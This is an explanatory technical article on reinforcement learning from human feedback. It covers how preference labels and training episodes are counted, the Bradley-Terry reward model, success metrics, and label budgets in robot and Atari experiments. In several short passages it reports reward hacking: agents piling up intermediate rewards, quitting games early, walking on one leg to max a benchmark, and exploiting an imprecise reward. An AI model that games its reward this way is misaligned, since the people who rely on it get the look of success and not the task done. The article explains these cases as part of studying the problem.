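# Human labels and training episodes: how many of each it takes to align an agent with a learned reward model

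## What is counted when an agent learns from human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains software to behave as people want when nobody can describe that behaviour in a form a computer could check. People compare pieces of the software's behaviour, a second program learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the software towards behaviour the second program scores highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two research groups that proposed it independently in 2011. Researchers have since applied it to simulated robots, video games, image generators and, above all, the language models behind chatbots. The method requires judgements from people and practice runs by the software, both of which cost money.

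The second half of the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. An *agent* observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number, the *reward*, that scores that action. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions, now usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and an *environment step* is a single action within it and its result. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. At first its policy switches the heater on and off regardless of the temperature, and the room's temperature swings wildly. Heating a cold room brings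 more reward than heating a warm one, so over many episodes the policy settles into switching the heater on below 70°F and off above it.

### Goals without a written reward

A thermostat's designer can write the reward in one line, as closeness to the target temperature. Most goals are harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function of camera pixels and joint angles is high when the egg is properly scrambled. A designer can try a rough substitute, but training then optimises the substitute, which can lead to what is usually called reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues collect cases of agents that pile up intermediate rewards without ever reaching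 the goal, and of agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

The same problem arises in much of the work language models do. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) separates verifiable tasks, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that a computer can run, from non-verifiable ones, where quality is a matter of taste or creativity and the reward has to come from human feedback or a model of it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tests, roughly, whether better written criteria could shrink the second group. It uses 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts from seven creative domains, and predicts them with executable programs, banks of written criteria, and models trained directly on the judgements. The trained models captured something that the programs and criteria missed in every domain, including those where only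 correctness is supposed to matter. Taste presumably matters most in creative work, so the size of the gap may differ on other tasks. Still, it seems that some of what people want can be learned only by showing them examples and asking for their judgements.

Developers therefore use both kinds of reward together. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model, describes automatic checkers for logic and code and, for tasks that no checker covers, a reward model trained on pairs of responses.

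Researchers ask people for comparisons rather than demonstrations or scores for three reasons. Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Some behaviour is also impossible for a human to demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, even though anyone can see whether the robot has done it. Finally, Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

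### The training loop

The agent acts first, and the software records what it does. A simulated robot typically starts with a random policy and moves aimlessly. A language model starts with a much better policy because it has already learned from a vast amount of text and, usually, from example answers that people wrote.

Next, a person called the *rater* compares two pieces of the record. In the 2017 work, these were video clips one or two seconds long. The rater could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them, and the software dropped any pair the rater declined. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), raters still compare videos. They watch side-by-side videos of a robot doing tasks such as folding shorts and pick the better run on each of several criteria, some of which they name themselves. When the agent is a language model, the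 rater reads a prompt and two or more responses to it. A *preference label*, or label for short, is one judgement of which of two pieces of behaviour is better.

The third step trains the *reward model*, a network that scores behaviour, by adjusting its parameters so that its scores account for the raters' choices as well as possible.

Finally, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, using the reward model's score as the reward. For language models, developers commonly subtract from this score a penalty that grows as the policy's responses diverge from those of the model it started from. The penalty is meant to prevent *overoptimisation*, where too much training against the reward model keeps raising the score while the behaviour gets worse.

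The cycle then repeats. Raters compare examples of the improved policy's new behavior, and their labels are used to update the reward model. Christiano and colleagues ran all these steps at the same time, so the agent never had to wait for a person. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes separate stages that developers can repeat, though most of its comparisons were between responses from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

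Label collection is *online* when raters keep labelling the current policy's behaviour while it trains, and *offline* when all labels are collected before policy training begins. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the terms similarly. Its offline setting uses an existing set of preferences, while its online setting adds new labels chosen in light of earlier ones.

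### From choices to scores

Raters give choices and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The standard bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $R_A$ for the sum of the reward model's scores over all the steps of clip A, and $R_B$ for the same sum over clip B. The Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

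$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

For a language model, $R_A$ is normally a single score for the whole response. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

If the rewards in clip A sum to 3 and those in clip B sum to 2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. The reward model predicts that a rater would choose A about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 would give 0.88, and no difference would give 0.5.

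Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that such predictions agree with the labels. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B)} \big[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\big].$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0 if the rater chose A, the other way round if the rater chose B, and both are one half for a tie. In the example, a rater who chooses A adds $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, to the loss. A rater who chooses B adds about 1.31, and the fitting procedure responds by moving the two scores closer together or reversing their order. If many raters saw this same pair and 73% of them chose A, the loss would be lowest with the scores about one point apart. The size of a difference in reward therefore comes from how often people disagree, which no single label can reveal. (In practice raters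 seldom judge the same pair many times over, and the network has to pool what it learns from similar pairs.)

Unanimous raters pose a small problem because the loss keeps falling however far apart the scores move. Christiano and colleagues partly addressed this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. Under that assumption, the example's prediction of 0.73 becomes 0.71, and no prediction can exceed 0.95.

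The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same 0.73 as scores of 3 and 2, so comparisons can never fix the zero point of the scale. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) express this in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by saying that only reward differences are identifiable. Developers have to set the zero themselves. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shifted the scores so that answers written by the raters averaged zero. A label also doesn't show whether either option is good. Lambert notes that both responses to a prompt may be wrong, and the preferred one merely less so. Since a plain choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information, one would expect a reward model to need many of them.

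The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that all raters share one scale of reward and differ only by chance. But raters differ in ways that include expertise, attention, values and consistency, and Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model that ignores this variation can be biased. Collecting more labels from the same pool of raters would not fix this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of an average that may not match any rater's preferences.

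### Two budgets instead of one

Kaufmann and colleagues explain why it seldom works for a person to score the agent's behaviour directly, without a reward model. Someone would have to give a reward at least once per episode, training would stall until they did, and people find it hard to score behaviour consistently over long stretches. The biggest problem is the amount of feedback required, because agents of this kind can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" at that scale.

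*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that each InstructGPT policy trained for 256,000 episodes. If a rater spent one minute on the response from each episode, the rating would take about 4,300 hours per training run, or about two years of full-time work for one person. The developers instead had raters rank responses to about 33,000 prompts, fitted a reward model to the rankings, and used the model to score all 256,000 episodes. Those episodes used about 31,000 prompts without human labels, each about eight times.

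The reward model learns from behaviour that people have labelled, but the policy can also learn from behaviour that no person has looked at. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Training therefore has two budgets, where direct scoring would have one. The *feedback budget* is the number of labels, or the amount of rater time, that a training run may use. The other budget is the number of episodes or steps the agent runs. These use computing time in a simulator, while on a physical robot they take hours of operation and cause wear.

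Some methods learn from human preferences using labels but no training episodes. Direct preference optimisation, which Liu and colleagues describe as a one-stage alternative, adjusts a language model's policy directly from the labelled pairs. It fits no separate reward model and needs no new responses during training, so there is little trade-off between labels and episodes.

Researchers can check whether a given pair of budgets was enough if they know the *true reward*, which is the reward that the labels are meant to reflect. In most practical uses nobody can write it down, but benchmark games and robot tasks come with one. Experimenters can hide it from the agent during training and use it afterwards to grade the policy. They can also use it to label comparisons in place of a person. A *simulated rater* is a program that picks whichever clip has the higher known reward, or the higher score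 from a larger reward model, and its labels are instant and free.

### What an episode is

The word "episode" covers very different amounts of behaviour. For a simulated robot, an episode is one attempt at the task, which may last a fixed number of steps or stop when the robot falls over. If episodes end whenever the robot falls, the agent learns from the ending that falling is bad, even though no rater told it so. Christiano and colleagues replaced such endings in their robot tasks with a penalty that the agent had to discover.

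In a video game, an episode would naturally be one game, played until the lives run out. The same researchers hid lost lives and game endings from their agents, for the same reason, which turned each Atari game into one continuous episode. The number of episodes is not very informative in such cases, and steps or frames are the better unit.

Lambert describes one prompt and one response as a complete episode in ordinary preference training for a language model. The response may run to hundreds of words, but the reward model scores it as a whole and it counts as a single action. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this one-step episode with the many steps a model takes when it works as an agent, searching the web, calling other software and acting on the results. Ten thousand episodes might therefore mean ten thousand short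 answers or ten thousand long working sessions, and the sessions would take far more resources to run and judge.

A developer who wants an agent to reach a given standard has to decide how many labels to buy and how many episodes to run. That requires knowing how far each number depends on the other. The reward model lets the two numbers vary separately, but they are still connected, because the policy trains on rewards that the model has learned to predict from the labels, and raters can only compare behaviour that the policy has produced.

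## How are feedback budgets and time to alignment measured?

Researchers measure a feedback budget in labels, hours of rater time or money, or as the share of the agent's behaviour that people judged. They measure the agent's training in steps, episodes, generated responses or hours of computing. Converting between these units depends on details such as the length of a clip, so two experiments with the same number of labels may have required very different amounts of work from their raters.

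### Labels, hours and dollars

The most common unit is the label. In *PEBBLE*, a paper on training simulated robots, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) count each question about which of two clips is better as one piece of feedback. Some labels carry more information. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had raters pick the best of four responses, which spread the effort of reading each prompt over four responses. Such a label places the winner above three others and can convey up to two bits, compared with one for a choice between two. Five thousand of these labels contain 15,000 pairwise results, though the results are not independent.

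Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ICPL*, convert a person's choices among several videos into an equivalent number of pairwise comparisons. In each of five rounds, a language model writes six candidate reward functions, reinforcement learning trains a policy on each, and a person picks the best and worst of the six resulting videos. The person then picks an overall winner from the five round winners. Yu and colleagues count these 11 choices as 49 comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes five pairwise comparisons, finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, and picking the overall winner takes four, so the total is 5 × (5 + 4) + 4 = 49.

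Hours of rater time avoid this problem, but they depend on what the raters watch. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, raters took 3 to 5 seconds over an average comparison, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare entire runs. By using clips instead, Christiano and colleagues gathered about 100 times as many comparisons with less than 10 times as much human time. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Raters needed a while to understand a very short clip, but for longer clips their time grew roughly in proportion to the length, so the researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that proportional range.

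Counts of labels and training episodes usually exclude preparation. Raters were told to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, and Ziegler and colleagues wrote about 100 example comparisons to show their contractors what they wanted.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels take about five hours of work, which costs $36 at the US minimum wage. The day of computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that further savings in labels would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost nearly as much as rating. This holds when raters are low-paid and judgements are easy. With an expert at $100 an hour, the same five hours would cost $500, about 95% of the combined cost of rating and computing.

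### The share of behaviour that people judge

The "less than 1%" of the 2017 work is a share of the agent's steps. In the Atari runs with human raters, 5,500 labels each covered two clips of 25 steps, and the agent trained for 50 million steps:

$$\frac{5{,}500 \times 2 \times 25}{50{,}000{,}000} = \frac{275{,}000}{50{,}000{,}000} = 0.55\%.$$

At 15 steps a second, the raters saw about five hours of video out of some 930 hours of play. (Clips can overlap, so the share of distinct steps may be a little lower.)

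The share is a ratio between the two budgets, so doubling the number of episodes halves it even if the number of labels stays the same. The ratio also depends on what is counted. The same run had about 9,100 steps for every label, but only 182 for every step that a rater saw. Christiano and colleagues describe their overall saving as "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", which lies between the two.

Percentages from different papers may have different bases. *OPRIDE* (2026), which presents a method for learning from recorded behaviour, lists 10 queries as 0.1% and 100 queries as 1%. That implies a base of 10,000, so these figures cannot be compared directly with a percentage of 50 million steps. For language models, the percentage can be meaningless. In the offline runs of Ziegler and colleagues, 5,000 labels covered 20,000 responses. The number of responses equals 1% of the two million episodes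 in a training run, but the original model wrote them before training began, so none came from those episodes.

### Steps, episodes and hours

When every episode has the same length, steps convert easily into episodes. An online run in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) lasts a million steps, or 4,000 episodes of 250 steps. For a language model, the computation an episode takes depends on the length of the response in tokens, the words and word fragments that the model produces one at a time. In the simplest tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the model continued a passage by 24 tokens. Two million such episodes produce 48 million tokens, as many as 48,000 episodes with 1,000-token answers.

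Counts of labels and training episodes leave out wall-clock time. Yu and colleagues finished each experiment in less than a day on a machine with one GPU, but their 49 comparisons required 30 separately trained policies. Human raters had to wait several hours between rounds.

### Measures of success

When researchers know the true reward, they can compare the policy with one that trained on it directly. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, divide one average return by the other:

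$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{J_{\text{preferences}}}{J_{\text{true reward}}}.$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward that a policy collects in an episode. If the directly trained policy collects 1,000 and the one trained on labels collects 800, the normalised return is 0.8. It can exceed 1, since an agent sometimes learns better from a learned reward than from the benchmark's own reward.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, place zero elsewhere. Their experiments supply a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations, and they score progress from there:

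$$\frac{J_{\text{preferences}} - J_{\text{reference}}}{J_{\text{true reward}} - J_{\text{reference}}}.$$

If the reference policy collects 600, the agent that scored 0.8 on the first scale scores 0.5 on this one, so "80%" in one paper and "50%" in another may be the same result.

Success rate is the proportion of attempts in which the agent completes the task. It is easy to interpret but gives no credit for partial progress. A method with a higher return can also have a lower success rate. On a door-opening task, Cho and colleagues' method had the highest return of those they compared but a relatively low success rate. They suspect that the benchmark's reward is imprecise enough for an agent to exploit. If so, even the "true" reward is an imperfect measure of what its designers wanted.

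The usual measure for language models is the *win rate*, which is how often raters prefer a policy's responses to those of a baseline. It depends heavily on the baseline. A policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained on 5,000 labels to write positive text won 88% of comparisons with the original model, 77% with a model trained on an automatic sentiment score, and 48% with a policy trained on 20,000 labels. The win rate also depends on who judges. The researchers warned that evaluating a policy with the contractors who trained it shows only that it fits their judgements, which may include shortcuts. On sentiment, the researchers agreed with the contractors' choices among four responses only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

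Votes with few participants have a wide margin of error. Yu and colleagues asked 20 people to compare two jumping robots, and 17 preferred the one trained with human feedback. Even if those 20 were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 62% to 97%.

Theorists prefer *regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with acting optimally from the start:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \right],$$

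where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi_t$ the policy in episode $t$. Suppose the best policy earns 10 per episode. An agent that earns 4, 7 and 9 before reaching 10 has a regret of 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. An agent that earns nothing for three episodes and then 10 has a regret of 30, although both end equally good. This difference is important if bad episodes break a robot or harm a patient, and much less so in a simulator.

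Regret bounds often use one count, $T$, for both labels and episodes. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026), the learner receives one bit of preference feedback per episode, so the two counts are equal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove, under assumptions that include a reward linear in known features, that the regret of one version of their method grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. The average loss per round then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Their experiments use a simpler version that this bound does not cover.

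### Four ways to report efficiency

A *learning curve at a fixed label budget* plots return or success rate against steps. Lee and colleagues drew such curves for PEBBLE with 400, 700 and 1,400 labels on walking and running tasks, and compared them with curves for an older method given 1,400 or 2,100 labels. The curves show how quickly each agent improved and where it levelled off, but only for the budgets tested.

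Another approach sets a performance standard and counts the *labels needed to reach it*. With a simulated rater that always preferred the more positive text, Ziegler and colleagues needed 20,000 to 60,000 labels to do nearly as well as training directly on that rater's reward. This count can depend heavily on the standard. On a hammering task in *OPRIDE*, the score was 50.3 with 10 labels, 75.9 with 20, 79.1 with 30 and 79.9 with 100. Among the budgets tested, a standard of 75 therefore required 20 labels and a standard of 79 required 30, but 100 labels were not enough to reach 80.

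Researchers can instead hold the labels fixed and report the *episodes needed to reach a standard*. This measure shows how long an agent must train with the feedback it has. Of the four, it is the closest to what a developer waiting for a usable policy wants to know.

The ratio of labels that two methods need for equal performance is the easiest measure to compare across studies. Yu and colleagues report that their method needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than older methods, which they tested with budgets of 49, 150, 1,500 and 15,000. On most of the harder tasks, the older methods still performed worse with 15,000 comparisons, so the experiment can only give a lower bound on the ratio for those tasks.

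The ratio also doesn't account for the prior knowledge built into a method. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, Yu and colleagues' method scored 12.04, and PEBBLE scored 8.54 with 15,000 labels. The language model's reward functions scored 9.35 with no feedback, so much of the apparent saving came from the language model's prior knowledge. A run with no labels is an easy way to check for this.

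### Time to alignment

"Time to alignment" does not appear to be a standard metric in this literature, and readers usually have to estimate it from learning curves. Here it means the number of episodes or steps a policy needs, at a stated feedback budget, to reach a stated level of true reward or rater approval. For a budget of $B$ labels and a threshold $\theta$ on true reward, it is

$$T(B, \theta) = \min \{\, n : J(\pi_{n,B}) \geq \theta \,\},$$

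where $\pi_{n,B}$ is the policy after $n$ episodes of training with that budget.

A figure for time to alignment is meaningful only if both the feedback budget and the success threshold are stated. In the invented example below, two methods receive 1,000 labels each, and success is measured by normalised return.

| Threshold | Episodes, method A | Episodes, method B | Faster method |
|---|---:|---:|---|
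| 0.50 | 200 | 500 | A |
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 900 | B |
| 0.95 | never reached | 1,600 | B |

Method A is two and a half times as fast at the lowest threshold and slightly slower at the middle one. It never reaches the highest, perhaps because its reward model can rule out terrible behaviour but is too inaccurate to separate good behaviour from excellent. More labels might fix that, so a table for 5,000 labels could show yet another ranking.

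The definition uses the first time the policy reaches the threshold, which may be a fluke. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that a standard method's performance on several tasks rose and fell as it received more labels. A safer definition requires the policy to stay above the threshold over several evaluations. If only seven of ten runs reach the threshold, their average time makes the method look better than it is unless the paper also reports the three failures.

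### How totals mislead

The total number of labels can exceed the number of different queries. Ziegler and colleagues had five raters answer 5% of the queries to measure agreement, and they include these repeats in their totals. At that rate, 5,000 labels would cover only about 4,170 different queries. The totals also include comparisons collected to check the policy's progress, which another team might leave out. A reward model may not use every label throughout training. In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a 5,500-label run it was learning from just over half of them.

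Labels can outnumber episodes. For two of their tasks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues sample 19 episodes from each of two policies and label every pair that contains one episode from each policy. This gives 19 × 19 = 361 labels from 38 episodes. For a pandemic-management task, they sample 79 episodes from each policy, which gives 6,241 labels from 158 episodes. The policy is trained on separate episodes, but the pandemic task uses only about 2,000 of them per round, assuming that the batch sizes in the paper count steps.

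Those 361 labels give less information than 361 labels on separate pairs of episodes would. If a rater never made mistakes, a ranking of the 38 episodes would determine the label for every pair, and a person could produce that ranking with fewer than 200 comparisons. The simulated rater makes random errors, so the extra labels help to average them out, but they add no new behaviour to the data.

Cho and colleagues examined this difference using "dense" data sets, which contain comparisons of all pairs of clips, and "sparse" ones, which contain one comparison per clip. Their method scored higher on the sparse version in 10 of 12 cases, which they attribute to the wider range of behaviour in the sparse data. They also used an older data set called "2.5k Dense". If 2.5k is the number of clips, comparing every pair would take about 3.1 million labels.

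A paper's step count may or may not include practice before the first label. PEBBLE's agents first explore for 10,000 steps without feedback, and Lee and colleagues include those steps in their learning curves. Starting the curves at the first label would make the same agent appear to learn faster. Other methods rely on inputs that neither the label count nor the step count includes. *UBP2* (2026) lists several from earlier work, including reward models trained on similar tasks, previously recorded behaviour and human demonstrations. Its own method starts without any of these, so its label count is a fairer measure of the total effort.

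### B-Pref and later practice

Lee, Smith and their co-authors built B-Pref because the field had no common benchmark, which made results hard to compare across papers. In its four simulated tasks, a two-legged and a four-legged robot learn to walk, and a robot arm learns to press a button and to sweep an object into a hole. Its main measure is normalised return, with success rate used for the arm. It tests feedback efficiency by varying the maximum number of queries. The reported score is the interquartile mean of ten runs, which leaves out the best and worst quarters. To compare the methods fairly, Lee and colleagues gave them all the same exploratory pre-training and rule for choosing queries.

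B-Pref also standardises the simulated rater. Its "oracle" always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and five other raters each depart from the oracle in one way:

- one chooses at random, with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model;
- one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time;
- one skips a pair if neither clip earns enough reward;
- one declares a tie if the two clips earn similar amounts;
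- one is short-sighted and gives a step less weight the earlier it comes, so that a step ten before the end counts for about a third as much as the last.

The two methods that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well when the labels were correct and often poorly when the rater could be wrong. On the four-legged robot, the raters that skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than the oracle. So a budget of 1,000 labels is hard to interpret without knowing who or what gave them. A skipped pair yields no label, though a person would still spend time watching it.

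The benchmark's main comparison uses returns at convergence, when training has levelled off, so it doesn't rank methods by time to alignment. Recent papers seldom do so either, and their choices of units and scores still vary widely:

| Work | Feedback | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 49 comparisons, against up to 15,000 for older methods | 30 trained policies per experiment | Best task score from five experiments |
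| Cho and colleagues, online runs | Budgets from the PEBBLE paper | 1 million steps | Success rate and return |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | 361 to 6,241 labels per round | A newly trained policy each round | Scaled return, mean of three runs |
| *OPRIDE*, hammering task | 1 to 100 queries | Recorded behaviour | Task score at each number of queries |

The way a paper combines its runs can matter as much as its units. Yu and colleagues take the highest score each policy reaches during training, then the best of six policies in a round, the best of five rounds and the best of five experiments, so their final figure is the maximum over 150 policies. They also take the best of five experiments for the older methods, but a method such as PEBBLE trains only one policy per experiment. A maximum tends to rise with the number of attempts even when the method gets no better, so part of the gap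 between the methods may come from the scoring.

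## How many labels and episodes have robots and game-playing agents needed?

Published experiments with robots and games have used from 5 to 50,000 labels. Harder tasks account for some of that range. Much of the rest depends on what the agent has besides labels. Some agents have nothing else, while others have a few human demonstrations, a large store of recorded behaviour, or a network already trained on video. The number of new environment steps varies even more, from none to 50 million.

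### The first experiments, 2017 and 2018

Christiano and colleagues first trained agents on eight tasks in a physics simulator, from keeping a pendulum upright to making a four-legged robot walk. Contractors gave 700 labels per task, except on two tasks that one of the researchers labeled. A quarter of the labels were for random movements by an untrained policy, and the rest were collected at a decreasing rate as the policy trained. Other agents learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated labels, or directly from the true reward.

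With 700 human labels, the agents nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight tasks, although learning from labels was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model assigns reward to any behaviour that usually leads to high reward, so the agent gets useful feedback earlier. Other robot tasks may need more than 700 labels, because the true rewards in these tasks were simple formulas of positions and speeds. Each result with human labels also comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of five runs.

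The seven Atari games were harder. The agent saw only the screen, with the score blacked out, and trained for 50 million steps on 5,500 human labels. Simulated labels gave mixed results:

- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 labels were enough to match or come close to training on the true reward.
- On Seaquest and Q\*bert, the agents eventually came close but learned more slowly.
- On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a great deal but never caught up.

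Human labels usually did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, with two exceptions. On Q\*bert, the agent with human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. The simulated rater judged clips of the same length without difficulty, so more human labels of the same kind might not have helped. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent with human labels outscored the one trained on the true reward. The game rewards overtaking, which an agent rarely manages by chance, but the contractors tended to favour any progress towards it. A different algorithm trained on the true reward did about as well as the agent with human labels, so the advantage was partly due to how poorly the original algorithm learned from the true reward.

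The researchers also taught agents three behaviours that had no existing reward, and gave the labels themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 labels, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 labels. In Enduro, an agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300 labels and 4 million frames of play.

Raters have little to compare in games where random play achieves nothing. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested agents on nine games with up to 6,800 labels, most of them simulated, and again 50 million steps. Labels alone produced no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which both need long and careful exploration. The researchers then had the agent imitate a human expert's recorded games before it learned from labels.

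These demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. On Q\*bert, 1,100 labels with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one recorded game, was enough for a significant improvement. The demonstrations could also supply labels without extra work from the rater. Whenever the rater compared two of the agent's earliest clips, the software also paired each with a clip of the expert and recorded the expert as better, which added two labels to the rater's one. This assumes that the expert plays well. In Enduro the expert played rather poorly, and the demonstrations made the agent worse.

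### PEBBLE: exploring first and reusing everything

PEBBLE, the 2021 method of Lee and colleagues, needs no demonstrations. It saves labels and steps in three ways.

During the 10,000 steps of exploration before the first question, or about ten episodes, the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r_t = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert.$$

Here $s_t$ is the robot's current state, a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state among all those it has visited. The reward grows with the distance between the two, so a new posture gets a larger reward than one the robot has often been in, such as lying on its back.

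Exploring first reduces the number of labels needed because an untrained robot mostly twitches. Two clips of twitching look much alike, so a rater's choice between them gives little information about the task. The 2017 robot experiments used a quarter of their labels on such clips. After exploring, the robot moves in more varied and coherent ways, so even the first comparisons are informative.

PEBBLE also stores every step the agent takes. It uses soft actor-critic, an *off-policy* algorithm that can learn from the same stored step many times, including steps from the exploration phase. The 2017 experiments used *on-policy* algorithms, which learn from the current policy's latest behaviour and then discard it. Reusing steps mainly reduces the number of environment steps needed. It probably reduces the number of labels too, since raters can compare better behaviour sooner when the policy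 improves in fewer steps.

Stored experience creates a problem, however. Each stored step carries a score from the reward model as it was at the time, and the model changes with every batch of labels. An agent that learned from the old scores would be pursuing a mixture of outdated goals. PEBBLE therefore rescores the entire store whenever the reward model changes. Rescoring needs only computing time, and it lets each new label correct the reward for everything the agent has ever done. (Ibarz and colleagues had achieved much the same in their Atari agents by storing steps without rewards and computing the rewards from the current model.)

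When Lee and colleagues tested these parts on a walking four-legged robot, rescoring improved performance significantly. Adding exploration made the agent learn faster and perform better by the end of training.

The main comparison used three simulated tasks, in which a two-legged robot walks, another runs, and a four-legged robot walks. With 1,400 simulated labels, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. The researchers also rebuilt the 2017 method around PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, but with 2,100 labels it fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. Each method was compared with its own algorithm trained on the true reward, so the result isn't simply due to soft actor-critic being the better algorithm. Adding exploration improved the older method on two of the three tasks.

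On the two-legged tasks, PEBBLE collected all 1,400 of its labels in about the first 200 episodes, with a simulated rater answering 140 questions every 20,000 steps. Each question showed two 50-step clips, so the rater judged 14,000 steps of clips for every 20,000 steps the agent took. That is equivalent to 70% of the behaviour during this phase, compared with less than 1% over a whole 2017 run. Labels had become a much larger part of the total effort because the agent needed so few steps.

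Robot arms needed far more labels. PEBBLE again matched training on the true reward on six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated manipulation. Lee and colleagues tried 2,500 to 10,000 labels for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button, and 25,000 and 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. At the 2017 rate of about 1,000 labels an hour, a person would need more than a week of full-time work to provide 50,000. The starting positions and goals varied between attempts, which makes these tasks harder than repeating one fixed movement.

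The researchers acted as raters in a few more experiments, each of which took an hour or less. They used 50 labels to teach a cart to swing a pole, 50 to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, and 200 to teach the four-legged robot to wave a leg. They used another 200 to correct a two-legged robot that had earned the maximum benchmark score by walking on one leg.

Researchers used 900 labels to teach a robot to backflip in 2017 and 50 in a later experiment, an 18-fold drop, but nobody has compared the two methods on this task under the same conditions. In both experiments, the people who gave the labels also decided from video whether the robot had succeeded. Christiano and colleagues describe a robot that flips, lands upright and repeats, while Lee and colleagues report a backflip without defining success. Either robot might also have learned with fewer labels, since the figures only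 show how many the researchers gave. The walking and running experiments are better evidence of an improvement, though they show a much smaller one.

### Planning with a learned model of the environment

PEBBLE's dedicated exploration phase ends before labeling begins. *UBP2* (2026) keeps exploring while labels come in, using a learned model of the environment. This network predicts the next state from the current state and action, so the agent can simulate actions without using up real steps.

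Before each real step, the planner generates 512 sequences of actions, typically seven or eleven steps long, and predicts where each would lead. It gives each sequence a score:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left( \hat r_t + \lambda_r u^r_t + \lambda_d u^d_t \right) + \gamma^H \left( \hat q_H + \lambda_q u^q_H \right).$$

$\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at each step, $\hat q_H$ is the predicted value of everything after the last step, and $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. The $u$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the next state and the long-term value. Several copies of each network predict the same quantity, and wide disagreement between them suggests that they were trained on too little of that behaviour. The score adds this uncertainty as a bonus, so the planner favours sequences that look either good or informative. It refines its best sequences over six rounds, the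 agent takes the first action, and planning starts again.

When the label budget runs out, an ordinary policy trained alongside the planner takes over. At the scheduled rate, a budget of 500 labels would last about 100,000 steps on the door-closing task, and 10,000 labels would last about 500,000 steps on the hammering task.

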